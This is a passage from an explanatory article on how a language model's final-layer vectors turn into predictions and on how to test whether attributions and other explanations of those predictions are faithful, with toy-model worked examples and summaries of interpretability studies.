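# Using token embeddings in the final layer of a language model to explain its output

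## How a final-layer vector becomes a prediction

A language model is a neural network that takes the words so far and produces a probability for every word that could come next. With a different last step, the same kind of network can sort whole texts into classes, such as spam and not spam. Most current language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each piece of its input and changes these vectors layer by layer. The vector for a piece after the last layer is its final-layer vector, which papers and software also call the last hidden state or the final-layer token embedding.

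A language model computes its output from its final-layer vectors, and standard software can return them, so they are a convenient place to look for an explanation. To explain why a model answered "Paris", someone can score the vectors against the vocabulary, split them into parts, or measure the distances between them. Whether these methods explain the prediction accurately depends on how the model builds the vectors and what it then does with them.

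### From text to vectors

Before the network runs, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model often used in teaching, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its tokenizer treats a space as part of the token that follows it, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, so "Hello" at the start of a text and "Hello" after a space are different tokens. Calvin University's teaching notebook *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* runs GPT-2 on "Alice is my aunt, so my mother is her", which the tokenizer splits into ten tokens, one for each of the nine words and one for the comma.

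For each token, the network looks up an input embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum depends only on the token and its position in the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limitation with the word "bank", which has the same input embedding whether the sentence is about withdrawing money or about a swimmer beside a river. The network's layers then have to distinguish the two meanings.

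Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each block computes a vector for every position and adds it to the vector already there. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update for one position as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention output) + (feed-forward output)

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, so its final-layer vector is the input embedding plus 24 additions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They prefer that name to "embedding" because, in their view, parts of the vector at one position often hold information about tokens at other positions. The older name invites people to treat the vector at "France" as a description of the word "France",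 and nothing in the arithmetic guarantees that it is one.

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. An attention block consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and are unrelated to the prediction head described below. For a given position, a head compares that position's vector with the vectors at the positions it can attend to and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1. It then multiplies each of those vectors by a learned matrix, sums the results in proportion to the weights, and adds the total to the residual stream. In the text "The capital of France is", a head at "is" might put most of its weight on "France" and copy information about the country to the position of "is". The feed-forward block works on one position at a time.

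The positions that each position can draw on depend on the type of model. In a decoder-only model such as GPT-2, a mask limits each position to itself and earlier positions, so only the last one can draw on the whole text. In an encoder such as BERT, every position can draw on the whole text.

### From the last vector to probabilities

After the last layer, a decoder-only model rescales the vector once more, usually with LayerNorm or RMSNorm, both of which are described in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers from each of them, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds a learned offset. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both remove the overall size of the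 incoming vector, so making it ten times as long gives practically the same result. Because the divisor depends on all the numbers at once, the step is not linear, which makes it harder to treat the prediction as a sum of parts.

The normalised vector, z from here on, goes to the prediction head. The head is a large matrix that holds one unembedding vector for each token in the vocabulary. The score of a token y, its logit, is the dot product of z with that token's unembedding vector u_y: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the products. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes the same operation as multiplying the last state of the residual stream by the token's column of the unembedding matrix. Logits can be any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

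p(y|x) = exp(z·u_y) / Σ_y′ exp(z·u_y′)

Here x is the input text, and the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its head, an arrangement known as tied weights. When Calvin University's notebook feeds the input embedding of " her" straight into the head, skipping all twelve layers, the highest-scoring tokens are " her", " hers" and " herself". Without the layers, the head mostly returns the token it started from and related ones, so the layers have to turn a vector that matches the present word into one that matches the next. Skipping the layers does not give this result in transformers in general. Elhage and colleagues warn against treating the unembedding as the inverse of the embedding, and point out that the direct path from embedding to unembedding often helps to record which words tend to follow which, such as "Obama"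 after "Barack".

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a toy model whose vectors have two numbers, instead of GPT-2's 768, and whose vocabulary has three words. For the text "The capital of France is", the toy model produces the normalised final-layer vector z = (2, 1) at the word "is".

| Word | Unembedding vector | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 1) | 2×1 + 1×1 = 3 | 20.09 | 0.73 |
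| Rome | (1, 0) | 2×1 + 1×0 = 2 | 7.39 | 0.27 |
| dog | (−1, 0) | 2×(−1) + 1×0 = −2 | 0.14 | 0.005 |

The exponentials add up to 27.61, and each word's probability is its exponential divided by that total. The probability therefore depends on the logits of all the words in the vocabulary. Removing Rome from the vocabulary would raise the probability of Paris from 0.73 to 0.99, even though neither z nor the unembedding vector of Paris would change and the logit of Paris would still be 3.

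In this toy example, the first number seems to mean "city" and the second "French". The coordinates of real vectors rarely have such clear meanings. Elhage and colleagues observe that if you rotated the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, the individual numbers would all change but the model would behave exactly as before. The prediction depends on the relation between z and the unembedding vectors, so no single coordinate has to mean anything.

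### The same step in a classifier

A text classifier replaces the vocabulary with a short list of classes. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, showed that a pretrained encoder needs "just one additional output layer" to do well on a wide range of tasks. BERT places a special token, [CLS], at the start of every input, and the classifier takes its final-layer vector. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives the formula as

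p(y|x) = softmax(W_c h_[CLS] + b_c)

Each row of the matrix W_c acts as an unembedding vector for a class instead of a word. The head computes each class's score as in the toy model, then adds a constant from b_c. The [CLS] vector is the head's only input, so it must carry everything the classifier needs from the entire text, as *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) notes.

Decoder-only models have no equivalent of BERT's [CLS] token. *RELISH* (2026), which is about predicting numbers from text, attributes this to training: BERT learned to use [CLS] because its training included judging whether two passages were consecutive, whereas a model trained only to predict the next token has no task that involves the text as a whole. The usual substitute is the last token, because it is the only one that can draw on the whole text. *Dual-Tuned Experts* (2026) describes this set-up for Llama 3, using the last token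 that is not padding, the filler that brings texts in a batch to equal length.

Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, tested the arrangement on patents. They appended an end-of-text token and trained a small head on its final-layer vector, along with small matrices added to the otherwise frozen network. On a task with five classes, a Llama model with three billion parameters reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.86, compared with 0.854 for PatentBERT, an encoder specialised in patents. The Llama set-up trained about 12 million parameters, while PatentBERT trained 346 million. So one vector from the last position can hold enough information for the task, at least for texts like these.

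They also trained models to write the label out as text, and found no statistically significant difference between the best results of the two approaches. The choice still matters for explanation, because a model that writes its label does next-token prediction with the full vocabulary head, possibly over several tokens.

Another common design, mean pooling, averages the final-layer vectors of all positions before applying the head. In Yousefiramandi and Cooney's tests, using the last token scored within 0.01 F1 of mean pooling, while *RELISH* cites earlier work in which heads on the last token did worse. Accuracy may not decide between the two designs, but anyone explaining the output has to know which one is in use, because mean pooling brings every position's final-layer vector into the calculation. Some classifiers also have a two-layer head, so a class score is no longer a single dot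 product with the final-layer vector.

### The predicting position

Unless the model uses mean pooling, its output comes from the final-layer vector at one position, called the predicting position. This is the last token in a next-token model, and [CLS] or the last token in most classifiers. *VISIT* (2023) describes how, in models like GPT-2, the top layer's vector at the final token passes through normalisation, the unembedding matrix and softmax.

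The final-layer vectors at the other positions do not affect this prediction, because information moves between tokens only during attention, and no attention block comes after the last layer. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) uses this fact to simplify its analysis of a single-layer model, in which only the final token needs tracking after the attention block. The same is true after the last attention block of a deeper model. Attention in the last layer takes its input from the previous layer's vectors, so the vectors the last layer produces at "capital" or "France" cannot reach the output at "is". Replacing the final-layer vector at "France" with zeros would leave the probability of Paris at exactly 0.73.

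The word "France" may still have mattered a great deal, because attention at "is" could draw on its vectors in earlier layers. By the last layer, whatever "France" contributed is already in the vector at "is", mixed with everything else.

The scores at each position in a next-token model apply only to the token that comes right after it. Software can obscure this by returning scores for every position. The Hugging Face documentation, for example, lists GPT-2's logits as an array with one full set of vocabulary scores per token. The scores at "France" are the model's estimate of what comes after "The capital of France", and they would be the same whatever text followed.

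### Four questions about one prediction

People who ask why the model predicted "Paris" may want to know quite different things.

Someone who asks why the model predicted "Paris" may want to know which input words mattered. One way to find out is to delete "France" from the prompt, run the model again and see how far the probability of "Paris" falls. Ferrando and colleagues describe this test alongside methods that use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input embedding.

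Someone who asks why the model predicted "Paris" may want to know which parts of the model affected that prediction. The final-layer vector is a sum of contributions from the model's components, so it makes sense to ask how much a particular attention head or feed-forward block added to the logit for "Paris". A developer who wants to repair a fault needs this information, which a list of important words doesn't provide.

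Or they may want to know which training examples are responsible. The model predicts Paris after this text because of documents in its training data, and someone investigating a false or private statement in the output may care far more about those documents than about the prompt.

Finally, they may be asking which intermediate concepts the model represented, for instance whether it represented "a city in Europe" before predicting "Paris". Researchers mostly look for these in the layers before the last.

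Answering one of these questions may not answer the other three. The vector (2, 1) completely determines the three probabilities, but many different texts, sets of weights and training histories could have produced that vector. Each question also has plausible but wrong answers, so it takes a separate test to establish that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what produced the output.

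## What makes an explanation faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. In a transformer, that process is the arithmetic that turns the input embeddings into output probabilities. Any explanation short enough to read must leave out most of this arithmetic, so the paper argues for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. For example, a method might be faithful enough to rely on for film reviews but not for question answering.

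### Plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. To show how far plausibility can differ from faithfulness, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the supposedly important words in a text. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would trust the model more when the highlighting looked sensible, so they would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Because an explanation can be useful without being faithful, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness as a third quality, separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

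Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve people's opinions of the explanation. Anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

The two qualities also do not always improve together in real systems. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) gave two language models texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. The models had to classify each text, copy out the words that served as evidence, and explain the answer either in the language of the text or in English. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On this task, when Qwen2.5-7B explained its answers in English, its evidence overlapped more with the words that people had marked for Bengali texts (a score of 0.507, up from 0.375), but less for Chinese texts. For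 Hindi texts, masking the evidence changed the model's answer only 46% of the time, down from 72%. Accuracy barely changed.

### Decodable information

Information is decodable from a vector if someone can train a separate model, often called a probe, to recover it. Decodability is a property of the vector, but the faithfulness of an explanation also depends on what the language model does with the vector.

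Suppose the toy model from the previous section had a third number in its final-layer vector, which recorded whether the text starts with an upper-case letter. The normalised vector for "The capital of France is" would be (2, 1, 5), and without the upper-case letter it would be (2, 1, −5). Suppose every unembedding vector has a zero in third place, so that Paris is (1, 1, 0), Rome is (1, 0, 0) and dog is (−1, 0, 0). The prediction head multiplies the third number by zero, so the logits are 3, 2 and −2 for both texts. A probe could always distinguish the two texts by the third number, but the upper-case letter is not why the model predicted "Paris".

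This holds only if the third number is part of the normalised vector. Before the final normalisation, its size would affect the divisor for all the numbers, so changing it could alter the prediction even though the head ignores it.

The vector that a real classifier takes as input can contain a lot of information that doesn't affect the output. For example, a linear head with two classes might take a vector of 768 numbers. Its output probabilities depend only on the log-odds (the difference between the two logits), which is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers plus a constant. The vector can therefore vary in 767 independent directions without changing the probabilities. A probe may find the author's dialect or the length of the text in those directions, but that information wouldn't help explain the predicted class.

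### Deleting words and keeping them

Many explanations take the form of attributions, numbers for how much each input token contributed to the prediction. The most common tests of them delete tokens and run the model again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two such tests:

comprehensiveness = p(c | x) − p(c | x without R)

sufficiency = p(c | x) − p(c | R alone)

Here x is the text, c is the class the model predicts for the full text, and R is the set of tokens with the highest attributions. If R drove the prediction, removing it should lower the model's confidence a lot, so a high comprehensiveness score is good. Keeping only R should lower the confidence very little, so a low sufficiency score is good.

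The table gives invented figures for a classifier that predicts "positive" for two short film reviews.

| Review | R | Full text | Without R | R alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brilliant, moving film | brilliant | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The film was not bad | not | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

"Brilliant" scores well on sufficiency because the word alone is enough for a positive prediction, but it scores badly on comprehensiveness because "moving" still supports that prediction when "brilliant" is removed. Removing "not" makes the review negative, so it scores well on comprehensiveness. Its sufficiency score is low because its effect comes from reversing "bad", and it provides little evidence on its own. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that deletion tests assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, and both of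 these reviews break that assumption.

An explanation could pass both tests by selecting the whole text, so the number of selected tokens has to be the same for every method. DeYoung and colleagues either selected the average number of tokens that people marked as evidence in each dataset, or averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They also scored random attributions for comparison. In the averaged results, gradient attributions had better comprehensiveness than attention weights on all seven datasets, but attention weights had better sufficiency on five.

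Readers need to check whether a higher score is better in a given paper. Banerjee and colleagues measure sufficiency by how often the prediction stays the same when the model gets only the evidence, so a higher score is better. For Hindi texts, sufficiency rose from 0.253 to 0.387 when the explanations were in English, while comprehensiveness fell. Like "brilliant", the evidence was then more able to support the prediction alone but less necessary to it.

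### Changing an input or a vector

Deletion is the simplest intervention test. In general, the experimenter uses the explanation to predict how a change will affect the output, makes the change, and runs the model again. If "France" is the reason for "Paris", then replacing "France" with "Italy" should make "Rome" more probable than "Paris". Replacing "France" is more informative than deleting it, because it tests a prediction about the new answer as well as the loss of the old one.

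The same approach works inside the model. In the toy model with two numbers, z = (2, 1), we can test the explanation that the model favours Paris over Rome because of the second number. Setting that number to zero lowers the logit of Paris from 3 to 2, level with Rome, so the log-odds between them falls from 1 to 0, as the explanation implies. Raising the first number from 2 to 3 adds 1 to both logits and leaves the log-odds at 1. The first number therefore helps to explain why the model predicted a city and not "dog", but not why it favoured Paris over Rome.

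Experimenters can test an explanation on a real model by replacing a vector, or part of one, with its counterpart from a run on another text, such as "The capital of Italy is". They must replace only the part that the explanation singles out. Replacing the whole final-layer vector at the predicting position always gives exactly the other text's probabilities, so even a wrong explanation would pass.

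The intervention also has to match the claim. To test whether the word "France" mattered, the experimenter has to change the input, because zeroing the final-layer vector at "France" cannot affect the prediction at "is".

### Text unlike the training data

Deleting half the tokens of a review leaves fragments unlike the text the model was trained on. The model's confidence may then fall because the input is unusual, whether or not the deleted words were important. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem.

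Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual such inputs are for two versions of Gemma-2b, a small Google model. They counted a text as abnormal if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. For the general instruction-following version, erasing the top-ranked tokens of film-review sentences made between 20% and 81% of them abnormal, depending on the attribution method. Replacing the tokens with a "mask" or "unknown" symbol made over 93% abnormal. For the version fine-tuned to classify these reviews, at most 2.3% of the altered sentences were abnormal. So the problem seems to be most serious for general-purpose models, which are now the ones people most often want to explain.

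One reply is to remove only part of the information in each token instead of deleting whole tokens. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) describes a version in which the experimenter randomly sets some of the numbers in each token's input embedding to zero. Tokens with higher attributions lose more of their numbers in the comprehensiveness test and keep more of them in the sufficiency test.

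*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports a flaw in a closely related test, which keeps or zeroes whole embeddings. A method that gives high scores to many words keeps more of the text, and so gets a better sufficiency score without being any more accurate. On film reviews, random attributions kept about 80 words on average and beat DeepLIFT, an established method, which kept about 20. Huang and Chan therefore rescaled the attributions so that every method kept the same expected share of the words, and repeated the test for shares from 5% to 95%. Random attributions then had the worst average sufficiency on both models tested, but on one of the models they still beat three published methods on comprehensiveness. Either those methods are poor or the test is still unreliable, and we can't tell which from this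 experiment. Huang and Chan also acknowledge that a partly zeroed input is still not natural text.

To keep the text fluent, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained a second language model, the editor, to rewrite the top-ranked tokens so that the first model would change its answer. The editor starts by rewriting the top 10% of tokens and goes up in steps to 50%. The attributions that let it change the answer with the fewest tokens count as the most faithful. With the instruction-following model, only 1% to 11% of the edited sentences were abnormal. The rankings of attribution methods were also similar across three editors, whereas the rankings from erasing and masking did not agree.

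Counterfactual edits also have drawbacks. The result depends on the editor's skill as well as on the attributions, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that an editor might change the answer by exploiting a shortcut in the model. They tried the test only on classification. The differences between attribution methods were also small. For the instruction-following model on film-review sentences, the best method needed about 41% of the tokens and random attributions needed about 45%. On news articles, no method consistently beat random attributions.

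*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods in deletion tests depends heavily on what replaces the deleted content, so a result that doesn't specify the replacement is hard to interpret.

### How far the criteria disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that common criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Its example uses comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity to evaluate explanations of a model with four inputs, whose score is 20 when all four are present. Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict changes in the score, here as the average squared gap between an input's attribution and the drop in score when that input alone is missing.

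| Inputs with the highest attributions | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three explanations is the best on one criterion because of how the inputs interact. Removing input 3 lowers the score by 2 and removing input 4 lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19, because each can largely replace the other. Infidelity doesn't capture this interaction here, since it is calculated one input at a time.

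The proof shows that such conflicts are possible, but not how common they are. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods using 17 metrics, on four models and eight datasets of documents that combine text, layout and images. Several of the faithfulness metrics agreed moderately or strongly with one another, though the team judged two, infidelity and monotonicity, to be unreliable. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but metrics that all work by removing inputs may share the same faults. Occlusion, which scored as the most faithful method overall, works by covering parts of the input and measuring the change in output, so tests of the same kind are likely to favour it.

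Metrics for explanations that a model writes in ordinary language seem even less reliable. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two of them to answers from four models on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions. The two metrics gave opposite results in 36% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and in 48% on average, which is about how often two coin tosses would differ.

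Disagreement between metrics does not show which one is wrong. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) addressed this by creating cases in which they knew the right explanation. For a question such as "Is Paris the capital of France?", they gave one copy of a model the false information that the capital is Berlin, and another copy the false information that it is London. In most experiments, they did this by adding the information to the prompt. Both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons. For the first copy, a sound metric should therefore score the explanation that mentions Berlin higher than the one that mentions London. They tested seven metrics on four tasks, and all seven often did no better than chance.

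Those seven metrics are for written explanations, so the result does not transfer directly to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) defends its use of both metrics by citing a 2022 study by Chan and colleagues, in which both compared well with four other measures at favouring the more faithful explanations. But according to Zaman and Srivastava, the unfaithful explanations in that study were random attributions. Telling real attributions from random ones is an easy test, and passing it doesn't show that the metrics can rank two serious methods correctly.

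*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. This is better than relying on one, but it doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the answer depends on what the explanation is meant to show. A list of important words could mean that the prediction depends on those words or that they are enough to produce it. Comprehensiveness tests the first meaning, and sufficiency tests the second. A good comprehensiveness score therefore shows only that removing these words from this text, in this particular way, lowers the model's confidence in this answer. Other words may matter just as much, as "moving" did in the film review. The score also doesn't show how the words affected the final-layer vector, which would require an intervention on the vector itself.

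Shanklin and colleagues give an example from lending, where US law requires lenders to state their main reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. A method that divides joint effects equally assigns 2 to each factor in the pair, so a notice limited to two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either factor in the pair would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. The notice may fairly describe how much each factor contributed, but it would mislead an applicant who wanted to know what to fix first.

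## What the vector at the predicting position explains exactly

Most claims about why a model made a prediction need testing, because nobody can follow the arithmetic of all the layers by hand. But once the model has computed z, the normalised vector at the predicting position, the prediction head only takes dot products and applies softmax. Some statements about how z leads to the prediction therefore follow from algebra alone and hold for every text.

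### Comparing two words

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives the log-probability of a word a:

log p(a) = z·u_a − log Σ_y exp(z·u_y)

The last term depends on the whole vocabulary, but it is the same for every word. Subtracting the log-probability of another word, b, cancels it:

log p(a) − log p(b) = z·u_a − z·u_b = z·(u_a − u_b)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a over b. The odds between the two words therefore depend only on how far z extends in the direction u_a − u_b. Moving z at right angles to that direction does not change the odds between a and b, even if it changes the probabilities of other words.

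In the toy model, the direction for Paris over Rome is (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1). With z = (2, 1), the log-odds is (2, 1)·(0, 1) = 1, so Paris is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as probable as Rome, which matches the probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Changing the first number of z in the previous section did not change this comparison because the direction's first number is 0. For Paris over dog, the direction is (2, 1) and the log-odds is 5, with the first number of z contributing 4.

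The identity also holds for a classifier, except that the biases in its head add b_a − b_b to the log-odds. If the head has two layers, the identity applies to the input to the second layer, not to the final-layer vector.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) points out that subtracting one token's log-probability from another's gives their log-odds. Some companies release log-probabilities for their closed models, so outsiders can measure how far z extends in the direction u_a − u_b without seeing z. They cannot recover a single logit from its log-probability, because the term that cancels in the subtraction depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary.

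### Why a single logit explains little

Adding 100 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when softmax divides by the total. Logits of 103, 102 and 98 give the same three probabilities as 3, 2 and −2. We therefore can't work out the probability of Paris from its logit of 3 without knowing the other logits.

This complicates any attempt to divide a logit into contributions. Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, note that adding one fixed vector to every unembedding vector leaves a model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose we add (−2, 0) to each unembedding vector in the toy model. Paris becomes (−1, 1), and its logit falls from 3 to −1. Every other logit also falls by 4. The first number of z contributed 2×1 = 2 to the logit of Paris in the original model, but now contributes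 2×(−1) = −2. Judged by the logit, the first number appears to support Paris in the original model and oppose it in the new one, even though the two models give identical probabilities for every text. Its contribution to the log-odds of Paris over Rome is zero in both models.

A common remedy is to subtract the average unembedding vector from the word's own, as Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) do in *Every Component Is a Lookup*. The result no longer depends on the arbitrary shift, but it is still a comparison with the average of the whole vocabulary. In the toy model the average logit is 1, so Paris scores 2. In GPT-2 the average gives equal weight to all 50,257 tokens, most of which are implausible after "The capital of France is", so it is usually clearer to compare the word with a specific alternative.

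### Choosing the alternative

"Why Paris rather than Rome?" is a better question than "Why Paris?" for another reason. To predict a word, a model has to get many things right at once, including part of speech, tense and meaning. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Standard attribution methods usually give the most weight to the last word before the prediction, here "from", which explains the "-ing" and little else. Asking why the model preferred "barking" to "crying" highlights "dog", and replacing "crying" with "walking" in the question highlights "stop".

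"Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations" adapts three attribution methods to explain the difference between two words' scores, and tests them on pairs of sentences in which grammar decides the right word. For example, in "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" rules out "herself". These contrastive versions generally ranked the deciding word higher than the original methods did, and the originals did not always beat random scores. Ten graduate students also guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with an ordinary gradient-based one and 65.6% with its contrastive version.

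These gains are modest, and neither test measures faithfulness directly. A method scores well on the grammar test by finding the evidence that a model ought to use, but the model may have used something else. The better argument for contrast is algebraic, since the model's probabilities determine the difference between two logits but not the value of a single logit.

The explanation still depends on the choice of alternative, as the toy model's comparisons with Rome and with dog show. A contrastive explanation is therefore incomplete unless it names both words.

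The alternative should also stay the same throughout an experiment. If an experimenter always compares Paris with the highest-scoring other token, an intervention may change which token that is, and the scores before and after would then be measured along different directions. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) avoids this by choosing both tokens before intervening, and treats the choice of score as part of the explanation under test. The comparison works even when the model answers wrongly, since neither token has to be the one it predicts.

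Real errors do not always have a clear alternative token. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected failures by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks and looked for the earliest token at which each answer went wrong. They kept a failure only if some replacement token would put the answer back on a correct path and the wrong token led it by more than 1 in log-odds, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable. Only 17% of the failures on tasks for AI agents and 41% of those in mathematics met these conditions. The rest may include errors that build up over several steps and cannot be traced to a single token.

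### Length and angle

A dot product is the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so the log-odds can also be written as

z·(u_a − u_b) = ‖z‖ × ‖u_a − u_b‖ × cos θ

where ‖z‖ is the length of z and θ is the angle between z and the direction u_a − u_b. For Paris over Rome, these factors are 2.24, 1 and 0.447, which multiply to 1.

In a head without added constants, lengthening z without changing its direction multiplies every log-odds by the same factor. Doubling z to (4, 2) would raise the log-odds of Paris over Rome from 1 to 2 and the probability of Paris from 0.73 to 0.88, but the words would stay in the same order. The direction of z therefore determines the ranking, and its length affects only how confident the model is.

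The final normalisation removes most of the freedom in the length of z. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes this geometrically. RMSNorm keeps the direction of the incoming vector and fixes its length, which places every vector on a sphere. The learned weights then stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid, so the length of z varies only with its direction. With LayerNorm, the learned offset also moves the centre of the ellipsoid away from the origin.

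Suppose the vector entering the toy model's normalisation is (5, 5) and the learned weights are 2 and 1. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square, 5, to get (1, 1), and multiplying by the weights gives z = (2, 1). Normalisation removes the incoming vector's length, which therefore cannot explain anything about the prediction.

The size of one part relative to the rest does matter. If we set the second incoming number to zero, the root mean square of (5, 0) is about 3.54, and z becomes (2.83, 0). The log-odds of Rome over dog depends only on the first number of z, so it rises from 4 to 5.66 even though the first incoming number has not changed. The identity is exact for z, but someone who applies it to the vector before normalisation will miss this effect.

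The unembedding vectors aren't normalised, so if two words' vectors make the same acute angle with z, the longer one gives the higher logit. In *Stolen Probability*, Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) report that in the small models they studied, the lengths varied widely while the angles fell in a narrow range. This suggested to them that length mostly determines the logits. But the length of a single unembedding vector is as arbitrary as a single logit. Adding (−2, 0) to every vector in the toy model made dog's vector three times as long without changing any probabilities. Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector doesn't change the length of a difference such as u_Paris − u_Rome.

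### What moves the log-odds

When an experimenter changes the text, z changes too. If Δz is the difference between the two versions of z, and v is the direction u_a − u_b, then the log-odds changes by Δz·v. Chlenski and colleagues split this into three factors:

change in log-odds = ‖Δz‖ × ‖v‖ × cos(Δz, v)

The length of v is fixed once we have chosen the two words, so the change in their log-odds depends only on how far the edit moved z and how closely that movement lined up with v. In the toy model, changing z by (2, 0) or by (0, 2) moves it equally far, but the first change has no effect on the log-odds of Paris over Rome and the second adds 2.

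Chlenski and colleagues at Meta tested whether an open model can stand in for a closed one when someone needs an explanation. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on four benchmarks. The main one was BoolQ, in which the model reads a passage and answers a true-or-false question. They deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time, 27,516 deletions in all, and recorded how the log-odds of the two answers changed. Then they measured how well one model's results predicted another's, using r², which is 0 for no linear relationship and 1 for a perfect one.

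| Quantity compared on BoolQ | Models compared | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | All eleven | 0.72 |
| Change in log-odds after a deletion | All eleven | 0.45 |
| Distance that the deletion moved z | Five open models | 0.84 |
| Alignment of the movement with v | Five open models | 0.20 |

The deletions that moved z a long way were largely the same across the open models, but whether the movement favoured "true" or "false" was much less consistent. Most movements were nearly at right angles to v, and no cosine was much above 0.4. Deleting a sentence can therefore move the final-layer vector a long way while barely changing the answer, so methods that rely on distances between vectors can mislead. When the team deleted single words instead of sentences, the agreement between models on alignment with v fell to 0.02.

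The measured side effect of normalisation was between 6% and 16% as large as the direct effect, depending on the model, and worked against it about half the time. This is small enough to ignore in a rough explanation, but not in an exact one.

Much of the agreement on log-odds comes from the models giving the same answers, so the gap between 0.72 and 0.45 is only weak evidence that models often agree on an answer for different reasons. Among questions whose correct answer is "true", the two figures are 0.50 and 0.43, and among those whose answer is "false", they are 0.41 and 0.43. The low agreement on alignment is stronger evidence, because alignment concerns the part of the movement that affects the answer.

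Chlenski and colleagues say that the change in log-odds measures the causal effect of changing the input and is "not a complete internal mechanism". The three factors describe how z moved but don't identify the attention heads or feed-forward blocks that moved it. Two models could produce the same Δz·v through quite different computations.

### Words that can never rank first

The geometry of the prediction head sometimes explains a failure completely. Suppose we add a fourth word, cat, to the toy vocabulary, with the unembedding vector (0.5, 0.5). For z = (2, 1), its logit is 1.5, below those of Paris and Rome. No z gives cat the highest logit, so no text, even one about pets, can make it the top prediction.

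The reason is that the vector for cat is a weighted average of the other three:

(0.5, 0.5) = ½(1, 1) + ¼(1, 0) + ¼(−1, 0)

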